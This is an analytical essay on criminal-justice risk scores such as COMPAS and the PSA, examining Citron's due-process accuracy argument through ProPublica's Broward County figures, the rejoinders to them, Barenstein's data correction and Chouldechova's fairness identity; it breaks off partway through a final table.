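# Due process and accuracy in pretrial and sentencing risk assessment: what the argument assumes

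## Risk scores, their errors and the sentence about due process

Risk assessment in criminal justice estimates how likely a person accused or convicted of a crime is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. The estimate, called a risk score, is a number or a category such as "low" or "high" that staff compute from records or a questionnaire. Judges in the United States see these scores when deciding whom to release before trial and, in some states, when sentencing.

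Most risk scores use simple statistics. Developers use the records of past defendants to measure how closely each feature, such as age or earlier convictions, correlated with the outcome, then convert the results into points for each new defendant. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academic laboratories and civil society groups, classes these tools as basic forms of AI in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. Few of them use machine learning in the strict sense. *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), found that most tools in use rely on older actuarial formulas.

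Supporters hope that risk scores will spare people unnecessary detention and be fairer than cash bail or a judge's unaided impression. Critics say that the scores are often wrong and that the mistakes harm defendants. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of one tool, COMPAS. In a follow-up that July, its reporters quoted the law professor Danielle Citron on the purpose of due process, the constitutional guarantee that the state will follow fair legal procedures before taking away a person's liberty. Her remark contains a short argument about which mistakes a court's prediction tool should avoid first.

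### From arrest to sentence

Criminal procedure differs from state to state, but the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Justice System* sets out the usual sequence. After an arrest, the police give their information to a prosecutor, who decides whether to file charges. If the prosecutor files, the accused goes before a judge or magistrate without unnecessary delay. At this initial appearance, the judge explains the charges, decides whether there is probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe the accused committed the crime) and often appoints a lawyer.

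The judge also decides there, or at a separate bail hearing, whether to release the accused. The judge may require only a promise to return, set conditions such as regular drug tests, or require the accused to post money. Bail traditionally served to bring people back to court. Many jurisdictions now also permit preventive detention, in which a court holds a person, without meaning to punish them, because of what it expects them to do.

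Courts first use a risk score at this point. Staff compute it around the time of the arrest, and the judge reads it together with other information about the accused, who has not yet been convicted of the charge. Some of the people judges jail would have returned to court and committed no offence if released. Their detention is needless, but nobody can identify them afterwards, because there is no way to observe what they would have done outside jail.

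A preliminary hearing or a grand jury may then test the evidence, and the accused enters a plea. A guilty plea leads to sentencing. Otherwise, a jury or a judge decides at trial whether the accused committed the crime. Risk scores are irrelevant to that question because they concern future conduct.

Risk scores are also used after conviction. Courts often rely on a presentence report, written by a probation officer, which describes the person's background and may include a risk score. ProPublica's investigation *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) listed nine states where judges received risk assessments at sentencing, including Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin. Parole boards also use scores when deciding whether to release someone from prison before the full sentence has run. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation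 Report* (2017) describes one version of COMPAS for the presentence interview and another for prisoners who may soon be released.

The effect of a score depends on local practice. In a pilot in Kalamazoo County, Michigan, officers added COMPAS findings about people's needs, such as drug treatment or schooling, to almost 350 presentence reports within about a year. Both judges who took part said the additions had not altered their sentences but had changed how well the conditions of probation fit the person.

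### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is commercial software dating from 1998. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as Equivant. Each agency chooses which scales to use. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) describes its use in Broward County, Florida, the county whose records ProPublica later analysed. Staff took about half of the information from official files and the rest from a standardised interview in the jail. Each assessment took about twenty minutes, and staff carried them out in four daily rounds, three of them between 11:30 pm and 4 am. The items covered criminal history, past and current violence, earlier non-compliance, drug use, housing, education and work. The software produced separate scores from 1 to 10 for new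 offences, violence and failure to appear in court.

A COMPAS score is a person's rank within a norm group, a reference sample of offenders. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that the software compares each person's total with the group's totals and reports which tenth of the group the person falls into. Someone with a 4 looks riskier than 30 percent of the group and less risky than 60 percent. Scores from 1 to 4 usually count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A low score would not necessarily mean a low risk of violence if the norm group were unusually violent.

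For the violent offence scale, the software multiplies five items by fixed weights and adds them up: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance, and problems with education and work. Both ages carry negative weights, so being older now or at first arrest lowers the score. In Northpointe's example, a 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33 and has several arrests for assault and other violent offences scores 3, which is in the low band. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8, which is high.

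In Broward County, the judge at first appearances began receiving the scores in March 2009, but Blomberg and colleagues found it hard to tell how much the judge relied on them. Pretrial officers used a combination of the three scores to set supervision, and a combined score of 8 or more led to a recommendation of electronic monitoring. Michigan's manual is written for judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Northpointe cautioned users that its risk scales identify groups, "not a particular high-risk individual", and expected staff to disagree with the computed result in about one case in ten.

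The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a shorter instrument for the pretrial stage only. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, it uses nine factors: age at arrest; whether the current charge is violent; whether another charge was pending; prior misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions; missed court dates in the past two years; older missed dates; and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not use housing, work or drug use. Points for the factors produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for a new arrest, and a flag, present or absent, for a new violent arrest. Each result uses a different set of factors, so age, for instance, counts towards the new-arrest score but not the failure-to-appear score.

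Broward County merged its three COMPAS scores to set supervision, whereas Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids users to combine the three PSA results. Every report must also show the nine factors behind them. The judge keeps full discretion and reads the scores using a release conditions matrix, a local table that matches scores to conditions of release.

The tools also differ in what they predict. Northpointe designed its general scale to predict any new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Michigan's version predicts felony arrests within three years, and the PSA predicts arrests while a case is pending. A prediction about the same person can therefore be correct under one definition and wrong under another.

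### One hundred people and several kinds of accuracy

In a hypothetical example, a court releases 100 people, each with a low, medium or high risk score. Researchers follow them for two years, during which police rearrest 40.

| Score | Rearrested | Not rearrested | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Medium | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| *High and medium together: "higher risk"* | *30* | *20* | *50* |
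| Low | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Everyone | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The grouping of medium scores with high ones follows ProPublica. *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that ProPublica's reporters took it from Northpointe's own guide for users, which says supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

A false positive is a person labelled higher risk whom police do not rearrest in the follow-up period, and the table has 20 of them. A false negative is a person labelled low risk whom police do rearrest, and the table has 10. Angwin and colleagues opened their article with a real case of each. Brisha Borden, aged 18, scored 8 after she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter worth a total of $80. Two years later she had no new charges. Vernon Prater, aged 41, who had convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 after shoplifting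 tools worth $86.35. He later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse.

To turn such counts into rates one has to divide them by something, and the choice of divisor separates the measures from one another.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group rearrested within the follow-up period | 40 of 100: 40% |
| Overall accuracy | Share of all labels, high and low, that matched the outcome | 70 of 100: 70% |
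| False-positive rate | Of all people not rearrested, the share labelled higher risk | 20 of 60: 33% |
| False-negative rate | Of all people rearrested, the share labelled low risk | 10 of 40: 25% |
| Positive predictive value | Of all people labelled higher risk, the share rearrested | 30 of 50: 60% |
| False discovery rate | Of all people labelled higher risk, the share not rearrested | 20 of 50: 40% |

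A newspaper could truthfully call this tool 70 percent accurate or 60 percent accurate. It could also report that 30 percent of all labels were wrong, that 33 percent of the people who stayed free of arrest were labelled higher risk (the false-positive rate), or that 40 percent of the people labelled higher risk stayed free of arrest (the false discovery rate). The last two rates count the same 20 people but divide by different totals. A defendant who expects to stay free of arrest will care about the false-positive rate, because it is the chance that such a person is labelled higher risk anyway. A judge considering a higher-risk label will want the false discovery rate, because it is the share of those labels that are wrong.

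Overall accuracy can make a useless tool look good. If staff labelled all 100 people low risk, they would be right about 60 of them without distinguishing between any of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a more extreme example, in which fewer than 5 percent of people reoffend and a model that never predicts an offence is right more than 95 percent of the time.

Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which does not depend on the cutoff between low and higher risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC for the invented table is about 0.73. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and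 the PSA. Northpointe also relies on the AUC when it writes of "predictive accuracy" in its guide, so "accuracy" has yet another meaning there.

If the court instead reserves the higher-risk label for high scores and treats the medium group as low risk, false positives fall from 20 to 10, false negatives rise from 10 to 20, and overall accuracy stays at 70 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost ratio, which is how many errors of one kind a person judges as bad as one error of the other kind. Someone who thinks a false negative is as bad as two false positives will prefer the old threshold, because its errors are equivalent to 40 false positives, compared with 50 for the new one. The preference reverses, by the same margin, for someone who thinks a false positive is as bad as two false negatives. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi accordingly treat the choice of threshold as a normative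 matter that data cannot settle.

Calibration means that people with the same score are rearrested equally often, whatever group they belong to. Error-rate equality means that the false-positive and false-negative rates are the same for each racial group. Suppose the 100 people are divided into two groups of 50. Group A has 18 high, 12 medium and 20 low scores, and group B has 12, 8 and 30. In both groups, police rearrest two thirds of those with high scores, half of those with medium scores and a fifth of those with low scores, so the tool is calibrated. But with medium and high again counting as higher risk, the false-positive rate is 43 percent in group A (12 of 28) and 25 percent in group B (8 of 32). The false-negative rate is lower in group A, at 18 percent, than in group B, at 33 percent. Demanding fewer false positives is different from demanding calibration or equal error rates,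 because it concerns all 20 false positives across both groups.

All of these figures use rearrest to measure whether a person reoffended. The Partnership on AI distinguishes accuracy, how well predictions match the data, from validity, how well the data match the world. Rearrest data can differ widely from actual offending because much crime, as the Bureau of Justice Statistics notes, never comes to the attention of the police, and some of the people they arrest have committed no crime.

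### Citron's remark and the accuracy argument

ProPublica's May investigation reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, arguing that the scores were equally predictive for both groups and that unbiased scoring should be expected to produce such a disparity when the groups' scores are distributed differently. ProPublica's *July 2016 Archive* (2016) lists two replies, a technical one and a shorter one for general readers.

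In the shorter reply, ProPublica granted that black defendants were, as a group, more likely to be arrested for new crimes, but called this "not the whole story". The reporters argued that a tool that works well for judges can look very different to the defendants it wrongly classes as future criminals. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, similarly told them that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. ProPublica itself then added that the American legal system exists to prevent bias against defendants, and cited Citron in support.

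The reporters quoted Danielle Citron, then at the University of Maryland, as saying that "the whole point of due process is accuracy", to keep people from being falsely accused. She objected to a result that was 40 percent inaccurate and "skewed against a subordinated group", and called this way of thinking about accuracy "mind-boggling". The 40 percent came from ProPublica's comparison of COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County. In *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, published the same month as the Wisconsin ruling it discusses, Citron raised a related problem, that a score is hard to challenge when nobody outside the company knows its weights.

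Citron's remark suggests a larger claim, the accuracy argument. It holds that due process exists to secure accuracy, so prediction tools in criminal justice should above all avoid false accusation and needless imprisonment. The argument needs six premises. Citron stated three of them more or less outright: those about the purpose of due process, the 40 percent and the racial skew. The other three connect her two sentences to a rule for designing and using risk scores.

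1. **Due process exists for accuracy.** Fair procedure matters because it helps courts to get the facts right, and any other purpose it may have is secondary.
2. **A wrong high-risk label is like a false accusation.** An accusation concerns something a person did, and a risk label something a person may do. The premise treats a mistake about either as the same kind of wrong.
3. **This error matters more than a missed crime.** The cost ratio should weigh a false positive more heavily than a false negative.
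4. **The measured 40 percent is the relevant inaccuracy.** A single set of records yields several error figures, and this is the one on which a complaint about due process should rest.
5. **Its racial skew is a further wrong.** Black defendants suffer an injustice from the uneven spread of the errors, over and above the harm that each error does to the person who bears it.
6. **Better accuracy would mean less needless imprisonment.** Judges who received better scores would act on them, and would release people whom they now hold without need.

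## Broward County: what the 40 percent error figure measures

The fourth premise of the accuracy argument concerns the 40 percent error figure, and the fifth concerns its racial skew. Both figures come from ProPublica's comparison of COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, but they measure different rates. The 40 percent is a false discovery rate, the share of defendants labeled higher risk who were not rearrested, and it is slightly lower for black defendants than for white ones. The skew is in the false-positive rate, which is the share of defendants not rearrested who had been labeled higher risk.

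### From 18,610 scores to 7,214 people

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters built their dataset. They chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and dropped those assessed on probation, on parole or at other stages.

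The reporters then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75 percent.

Angwin and colleagues used a new arrest within two years as their outcome, the period for which Northpointe designed its general scale. The new offence had to lead to a jail booking and come after the one that prompted the score. They excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing court but counted misdemeanours, giving driving with an expired licence as an example. They left the separate score for failure to appear out of the analysis, although a judge setting bail is also concerned with that risk.

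ProPublica meant to exclude anyone it could not follow for two years, which left 7,214 people. It counted scores from 5 to 10, medium and high together, as higher risk.

### The full table

These are ProPublica's counts. The first column also includes 1,064 people who were neither black nor white in the sheriff's records.

| Label and outcome | All | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, not rearrested | 2,681 | 990 | 1,139 |
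| Low risk, rearrested (false negatives) | 1,216 | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested (false positives) | 1,282 | 805 | 349 |
| Higher risk, rearrested | 2,035 | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 7,214 | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Every measure defined earlier follows from them by division.

| Measure | All | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45.1% | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 65.4% | 63.8% | 67.0% |
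| False-positive rate | 32.3% (1,282 of 3,963) | 44.8% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| False-negative rate | 37.4% (1,216 of 3,251) | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value | 61.4% | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False discovery rate | 38.6% (1,282 of 3,317) | 37.0% (805 of 2,174) | 40.9% (349 of 854) |

The false discovery rate, which is the share of higher-risk labels that were wrong, is the only overall figure about those labels that is close to 40 percent. Of all labels, including low-risk ones, 35 percent were wrong.

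Police rearrested 61 percent of the people COMPAS labelled higher risk. If staff had assigned the labels by coin toss, the figure would have been about 45 percent, the base rate. Angwin and colleagues implicitly compared the 61 percent with 50 percent when they called the tool "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", which understates how much it improves on chance.

### Two numbers in one sentence

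The 40 percent error figure and the racial skew in Citron's objection come from different measures, though she treated them as features of one result. The error figure is the false discovery rate, which is 37 percent for black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, a difference that, if anything, favours black defendants. The skew she named is real, but it is in the false-positive rate, which is 45 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants.

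The reporters had confused the two before they quoted her. Early in the July reply, ProPublica correctly reported that about 60 percent of those classed as higher risk went on to commit new crimes, and that the rate was the same for both races. In the next paragraph, the reporters called the remainder "the 40 percent of predictions that were incorrect" and reported a racial disparity within it. They later wrote that "only 349 of the 1,488 categorized as higher risk" stayed free of arrest, but 1,488 is the number of white defendants whom police did not rearrest. COMPAS classed 854 white defendants as higher risk. The reporters then described the 45 percent for Black defendants and the 23 percent for white defendants as shares of higher-risk defendants. The correct shares are 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, which reverses the order.

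In the first version of *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported that the software "made mistakes" at rates of 59 percent for white defendants and 63 percent for black defendants. Those figures are positive predictive values, the share of high-risk labels that were correct, so the error made COMPAS look less accurate than it was. ProPublica later corrected the sentence.

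The table in the original article is easy to misread because the row "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend" has no stated divisor. The printed figures come from dividing by the people who stayed free of arrest. Dividing by everyone labelled higher risk gives 37 percent for black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, and dividing by all defendants of each race gives 22 and 14 percent.

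Citron's objection holds if we split it into two claims. About four in ten higher-risk labels went to people whom police did not rearrest. Among people whom police did not rearrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher-risk. The false-positive rate can serve as a single measure for both claims, but the overall rate is 32 percent rather than about 40 percent.

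### Which rate tracks "falsely accused"

As in the example of 100 people, the two rates divide the same number of false positives, here 1,282, by different totals. Errors in criminal trials can likewise be measured as the share of innocent defendants whom juries convict or the share of convicted defendants who are innocent.

*Value Cards* (2020), a classroom kit on the social effects of machine learning, gives each student a role. The defendant fears a false prediction of reoffending and wants a low false-positive rate, while the judge wants high overall accuracy. That division is a little too simple. Once a defendant has been labelled higher-risk, both the judge and the defence lawyer need the false discovery rate, which is the share of people with that label who do not reoffend. The lawyer's best available argument is that this share is four in ten.

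The words "falsely accused" still fit the false-positive rate better. Citron was describing a protection that harmless people should have before anyone has judged them, and this rate measures how often such people are wrongly flagged as high risk. In Broward County, it was far higher for black defendants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out a weakness of the false-positive rate in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which is that it falls whenever more harmless people are added to the divisor, even if nobody already there is treated differently. Suppose police in Broward County had arrested another 1,795 black people who posed no risk, and COMPAS had scored them all low. The false-positive rate for black defendants would have halved to 22 percent, just below the white rate. The same 805 people would still have been mislabeled, and many more harmless people would have spent time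 in custody. Anyone who uses the rate to count false accusations therefore has to look at the number of people as well.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe argued from the judge's perspective. It called the false-positive and false-negative rates "model errors" and the false discovery rate a "target population error", and said that model errors were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". This reasoning is understandable, because an officer reading a score does not yet know whom police will rearrest and cannot sort people by outcome. But ProPublica was right that usefulness to officers is a poor test of whether defendants have a grievance.

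The company also accused the reporters of presenting model errors as if they were target population errors. ProPublica answered "Not so" in its technical response. The company had the stronger case on this point, because ProPublica made that mistake with the 45 percent figure in its companion reply for general readers.

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argues that the "correct classification statistics" show no racial bias. Ten years later, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) retells the dispute with the same figures and concludes that both sides were right. The two sides had measured different things, and Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that the two measures cannot in general both be equal across groups with different base rates.

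Northpointe's complaint about the grouping of scores is more relevant to the 40 percent figure. The company said the reporters had inflated both the false-positive rate and the false discovery rate by counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica replied that it had also tried a stricter grouping, in which only scores from 8 to 10 count as high risk. Under that grouping, the false-positive rates fell to 16 percent for black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, and the ratio between them grew from two to three.

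That answers the criticism about race but not the one about the overall level of error. Under the stricter grouping, far fewer people are mislabeled, and a larger share of the labels are correct.

### The rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

In September 2016, the criminal-justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, one of them at the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, published a reanalysis titled *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They stressed that they did not endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing. They worried that a mistaken accusation of bias would discredit tools that could help reduce imprisonment, and that judges would fall back on unaided judgement, which predicts less well.

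The analysis covered the 5,278 black and white defendants in ProPublica's file of people with complete case information. In the low-risk band, police had rearrested 29 percent of white defendants and 35 percent of black defendants. The figures were 53 and 56 percent in the medium band and 73 and 75 percent in the high band. Defendants with the same label thus had roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever their race, though black defendants were rearrested slightly more often. The AUC was also similar, at 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for black defendants.

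This is good evidence of calibration, and by the standards for educational and psychological tests that Flores and colleagues applied, it clears COMPAS of predictive bias. They went further and said that their reanalysis also called ProPublica's findings on false positives into question. Their own tables do not bear that out:

| Measure in the reanalysis | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, medium and high as higher risk | 42% | 22% |
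| False-positive rate, high only | 14% | 5% |
| False discovery rate, medium and high as higher risk | 35% | 41% |
| False discovery rate, high only | 25% | 27% |
| False-negative rate, high only | 62% | 80% |

The racial gap in the false-positive rate appears under both groupings, but the tables do undermine the 40 percent figure. When the label is reserved for high scores, only about a quarter of the defendants who received it were not rearrested. This cutoff also misses many rearrests, including four fifths of those among white defendants. Citron's figure therefore describes COMPAS with one particular cutoff, and a county could lower it by raising the cutoff, without changing any scores.

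Flores and colleagues also objected to using any cutoff. They wrote that COMPAS estimates a probability for each of three bands and makes no yes-or-no forecast. On this view, a medium-risk person who stays out of trouble does not prove the score wrong, just as an insurer who puts a driver in an expensive group has not predicted an accident. That describes the software fairly, but a judge has to decide whether to release the person, and that decision involves some cutoff even if nobody has written it down.

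They also argued that ProPublica had studied the wrong people. Northpointe developed the general and violent scales for offenders under supervision after conviction, but the reporters kept only pretrial defendants because Broward County mainly used the scores before trial. If the scales were unsuited to those defendants, the fault was in how the county used them, and ProPublica was right to test them on the people the county scored.

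### The regression and the likelihood ratios

ProPublica also made an argument for bias that did not depend on error rates. Its reporters fitted a logistic regression, a model of how several factors together change the odds of an outcome, to data on 6,172 defendants. They tested whether race was still linked to a medium or high score after they allowed for age, sex, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether police rearrested the person within two years.

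Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score, based on the model's coefficients for a baseline defendant. The baseline is a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier offences and is not rearrested. His estimated chance of a medium or high score is 18 percent if he is white and 26 percent if he is black. This 45 percent difference is unrelated to the false-positive rate of the same size.

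Flores and colleagues thought ProPublica's model was backwards because it used rearrest to predict the score, even though the score comes first. They added that a valid test should give higher average scores to a group with a higher rearrest rate. ProPublica answered that it was checking whether black and white defendants with similar characteristics received similar scores, not trying to forecast rearrest. It found that their scores differed.

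That answer is reasonable as a statement of purpose, but "similar" covers only the handful of factors in the model. COMPAS uses others, though it has no question about race. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, told Angwin and colleagues that it was hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out would reduce accuracy. Such items could produce the gap in the regression, but the regression cannot show whether they improve the forecast. Flores and colleagues instead predicted rearrest from the score, and found that race added no significant information once the score was known.

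ProPublica also relied on likelihood ratios. The ratio is the share of rearrested people who had the higher-risk label divided by the share of other people who had it, and it measures how much the label should raise one's estimate of the odds of rearrest. It was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. In the technical response, the reporters concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. But in their own table, 59 percent of white defendants with higher scores were rearrested, compared with 63 percent of black defendants. The label raised the odds more for white defendants, but their odds were lower to begin with, and the likelihood ratio has to be multiplied by those starting odds. For white defendants they were 966 to 1,488, or 0.65, and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45, which is a probability of 59 percent.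 For black defendants they were 1.06, and multiplying by 1.61 gives 1.70, or 63 percent.

### Barenstein's correction

For three years, supporters and critics of COMPAS argued over a data file that contained a serious error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the error by plotting the dates when staff had scored the defendants. Barenstein, then an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, did the study independently of that job.

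ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. The reporters dropped people scored after that date unless police had rearrested them. The last nine months of the sample therefore contained 998 people, all of them rearrested, and neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed this.

Barenstein removed the 998, which left 6,216 people and lowered the base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. An earlier cutoff, meant to allow for time people had spent in jail, gave almost the same result. The table compares each measure before and after the correction, using Barenstein's counts for each group.

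| Measure | All | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45.1% → 36.2% | 51.4% → 42.8% | 39.4% → 30.2% |
| False discovery rate | 38.6% → 47.6% | 37.0% → 45.4% | 40.9% → 51.4% |
| False-positive rate | 32.3%, unchanged | 44.8%, unchanged | 23.5%, unchanged |
| False-negative rate | 37.4% → 37.3% | 28.0% → 27.9% | 47.7% → 48.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 65.4% → 65.8% | 63.8% → 62.4% | 67.0% → 68.9% |

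The false-positive rate cannot change, because it is calculated only from people whom police did not rearrest, and police had rearrested all 998 of the people removed. The false-negative rate hardly changes, because the removed people had much the same mix of scores as the other rearrested defendants. The false discovery rate rises sharply, because the removal eliminates 623 seemingly correct higher-risk labels but leaves all 1,282 false positives.

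Citron's 40 percent figure was therefore too low. In the corrected data, nearly half of the higher-risk labels went to people who were not rearrested, and among white defendants the share was slightly more than half. This strengthens her complaint about the level of error. The false discovery rate is still lower for black defendants than for white defendants, and ProPublica's finding about false-positive rates still holds.

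The correction does weaken another of ProPublica's claims. In the July reply, the reporters said that COMPAS rated 59 percent of black defendants higher-risk when 51 percent reoffended. They said it underestimated white defendants, rating 35 percent higher-risk when 39 percent reoffended. In the corrected file, 57 percent of black defendants were rated higher-risk and 43 percent were rearrested, compared with 32 and 30 percent of white defendants. The gap between ratings and rearrests therefore grows for black defendants, and the underestimate for white defendants disappears.

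Researchers still use the uncorrected file. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and machine judgements, uses its 7,214 cases and a test set in which 47 percent of people were rearrested.

### Rearrest as a record of offending

The gap between rearrest and actual offending affects all of these figures. Some of the 1,282 false positives will have committed undetected offences, so their labels were correct. Of the 2,035 people whose labels seemed correct, some may have committed no new offence. "Falsely accused" applies most literally to them, but ProPublica's tables count them as correct predictions by COMPAS. Barenstein adds that the reporters searched only Florida records, so someone who moved away and was arrested in another state could be counted as not rearrested.

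Missed offences would affect the comparison between black and white defendants less if arrests missed the same share in every group, but there is good reason to doubt that they do. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for offences that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offences. ProPublica's outcome included many minor crimes.

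Suppose that 20 percent of the white defendants and 5 percent of the black defendants who were labelled higher-risk but not rearrested had reoffended undetected. Measured by reoffending, the false discovery rate would then be about 33 percent for white defendants and 35 percent for black defendants, which reverses the order in ProPublica's counts. The 20 and 5 percent figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The finding that the 40 percent is not skewed against black defendants therefore holds for rearrest but may not hold for reoffending. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call COMPAS unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending.

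Many researchers treat arrests for violent crime as a less biased measure of offending because police have less discretion over whether to make them. Fogliato and colleagues tested that assumption on about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one offender and one victim, that police reported in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Florida was not among them. Within a given state, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were black. The researchers suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The bias in violent arrests can be in the opposite direction from the bias in drug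 arrests, so no single correction would fix the Broward figures.

The error is also larger when the outcome is narrower. ProPublica checked the separate COMPAS score for violence against new arrests for murder, manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. Police arrested 389 of the 1,986 people with medium or high scores for such a crime within two years, a false discovery rate of 80 percent. The rate was 79 percent for black defendants and 83 percent for white defendants, while the false-positive rates were 38 and 18 percent. Barenstein found the same mistake in the file on violence, so the true false discovery rate was probably higher. A judge who uses these labels to hold people before trial because they might be violent is relying on labels that were wrong at least twice as often as Citron's 40 percent.

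## Broward County again: fewer false positives or equal false-positive rates

Citron complained both that COMPAS was wrong too often and that its errors fell more heavily on black defendants. To answer the complaint about the number of errors, a county would try to label fewer harmless people higher risk. To answer the complaint about race, it would try to make the false-positive rate the same for black and white defendants. A change that achieves one of these aims can leave the other untouched or set it back. ("Harmless" here means only that police did not rearrest the person within two years.)

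The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both comparative and non-comparative complaints. A defendant makes a comparative complaint by objecting to being treated worse than someone else, and a non-comparative one by objecting to the treatment itself, whatever happens to others. The demand for equal error rates is comparative, but the demand for fewer false positives is not, because it would be just as strong in a county where everyone was of the same race. The fifth premise of the accuracy argument, that the racial skew is a further wrong, therefore needs its own defence.

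### Equal rates with more errors, fewer errors with unequal rates

In ProPublica's data, COMPAS labelled 805 of the 1,795 black defendants and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who had no recorded reoffense as higher risk. The table shows these counts alongside three hypothetical changes.

| Change | Black false positives | White false positives | Total | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 805 (44.8%) | 349 (23.5%) | 1,154 | 1.9 |
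| Label 318 more harmless white defendants higher risk | 805 (44.8%) | 667 (44.8%) | 1,472 | 1.0 |
| Halve both rates | 402 (22.4%) | 174 (11.7%) | 576 | 1.9 |
| Label 384 fewer harmless black defendants higher risk | 421 (23.5%) | 349 (23.5%) | 770 | 1.0 |

Labelling another 318 harmless white defendants higher risk would equalise the error rates and help nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off. Sparing 384 black defendants that label would equalise the rates just as well. Anyone who prefers to spare the 384 is also relying on the non-comparative demand for fewer false positives.

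Halving both false-positive rates would spare 578 people a higher-risk label, but harmless black defendants would still be almost twice as likely as harmless white defendants to receive one. The gap between the rates would shrink from 21 percentage points to 11, so the county would be more equal by the difference between the rates but not by their ratio. In the real data, ProPublica's stricter grouping of scores also narrowed the gap to 11 points, but it raised the ratio.

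These examples use hindsight to pick out harmless people. A county has no hindsight, so it can only move the cutoff or use better information. Lowering the cutoff for white defendants will also label as high risk more people whom police later rearrest, and raising it for black defendants will miss more such people. These tradeoffs limit the possible combinations of error rates.

### Chouldechova's identity

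Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* states that limit in one equation. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FNR the false-negative rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Out of N people, police rearrest pN. The tool labels a share 1 − FNR of them higher risk, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct labels. For every correct higher-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people whom police did not rearrest gives the false-positive rate:

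FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The Broward counts fit, as they must.

| Term | Black | White | Black divided by white |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p), the odds of rearrest | 1.059 | 0.649 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV, wrong labels per correct one | 0.588 | 0.691 | 0.85 |
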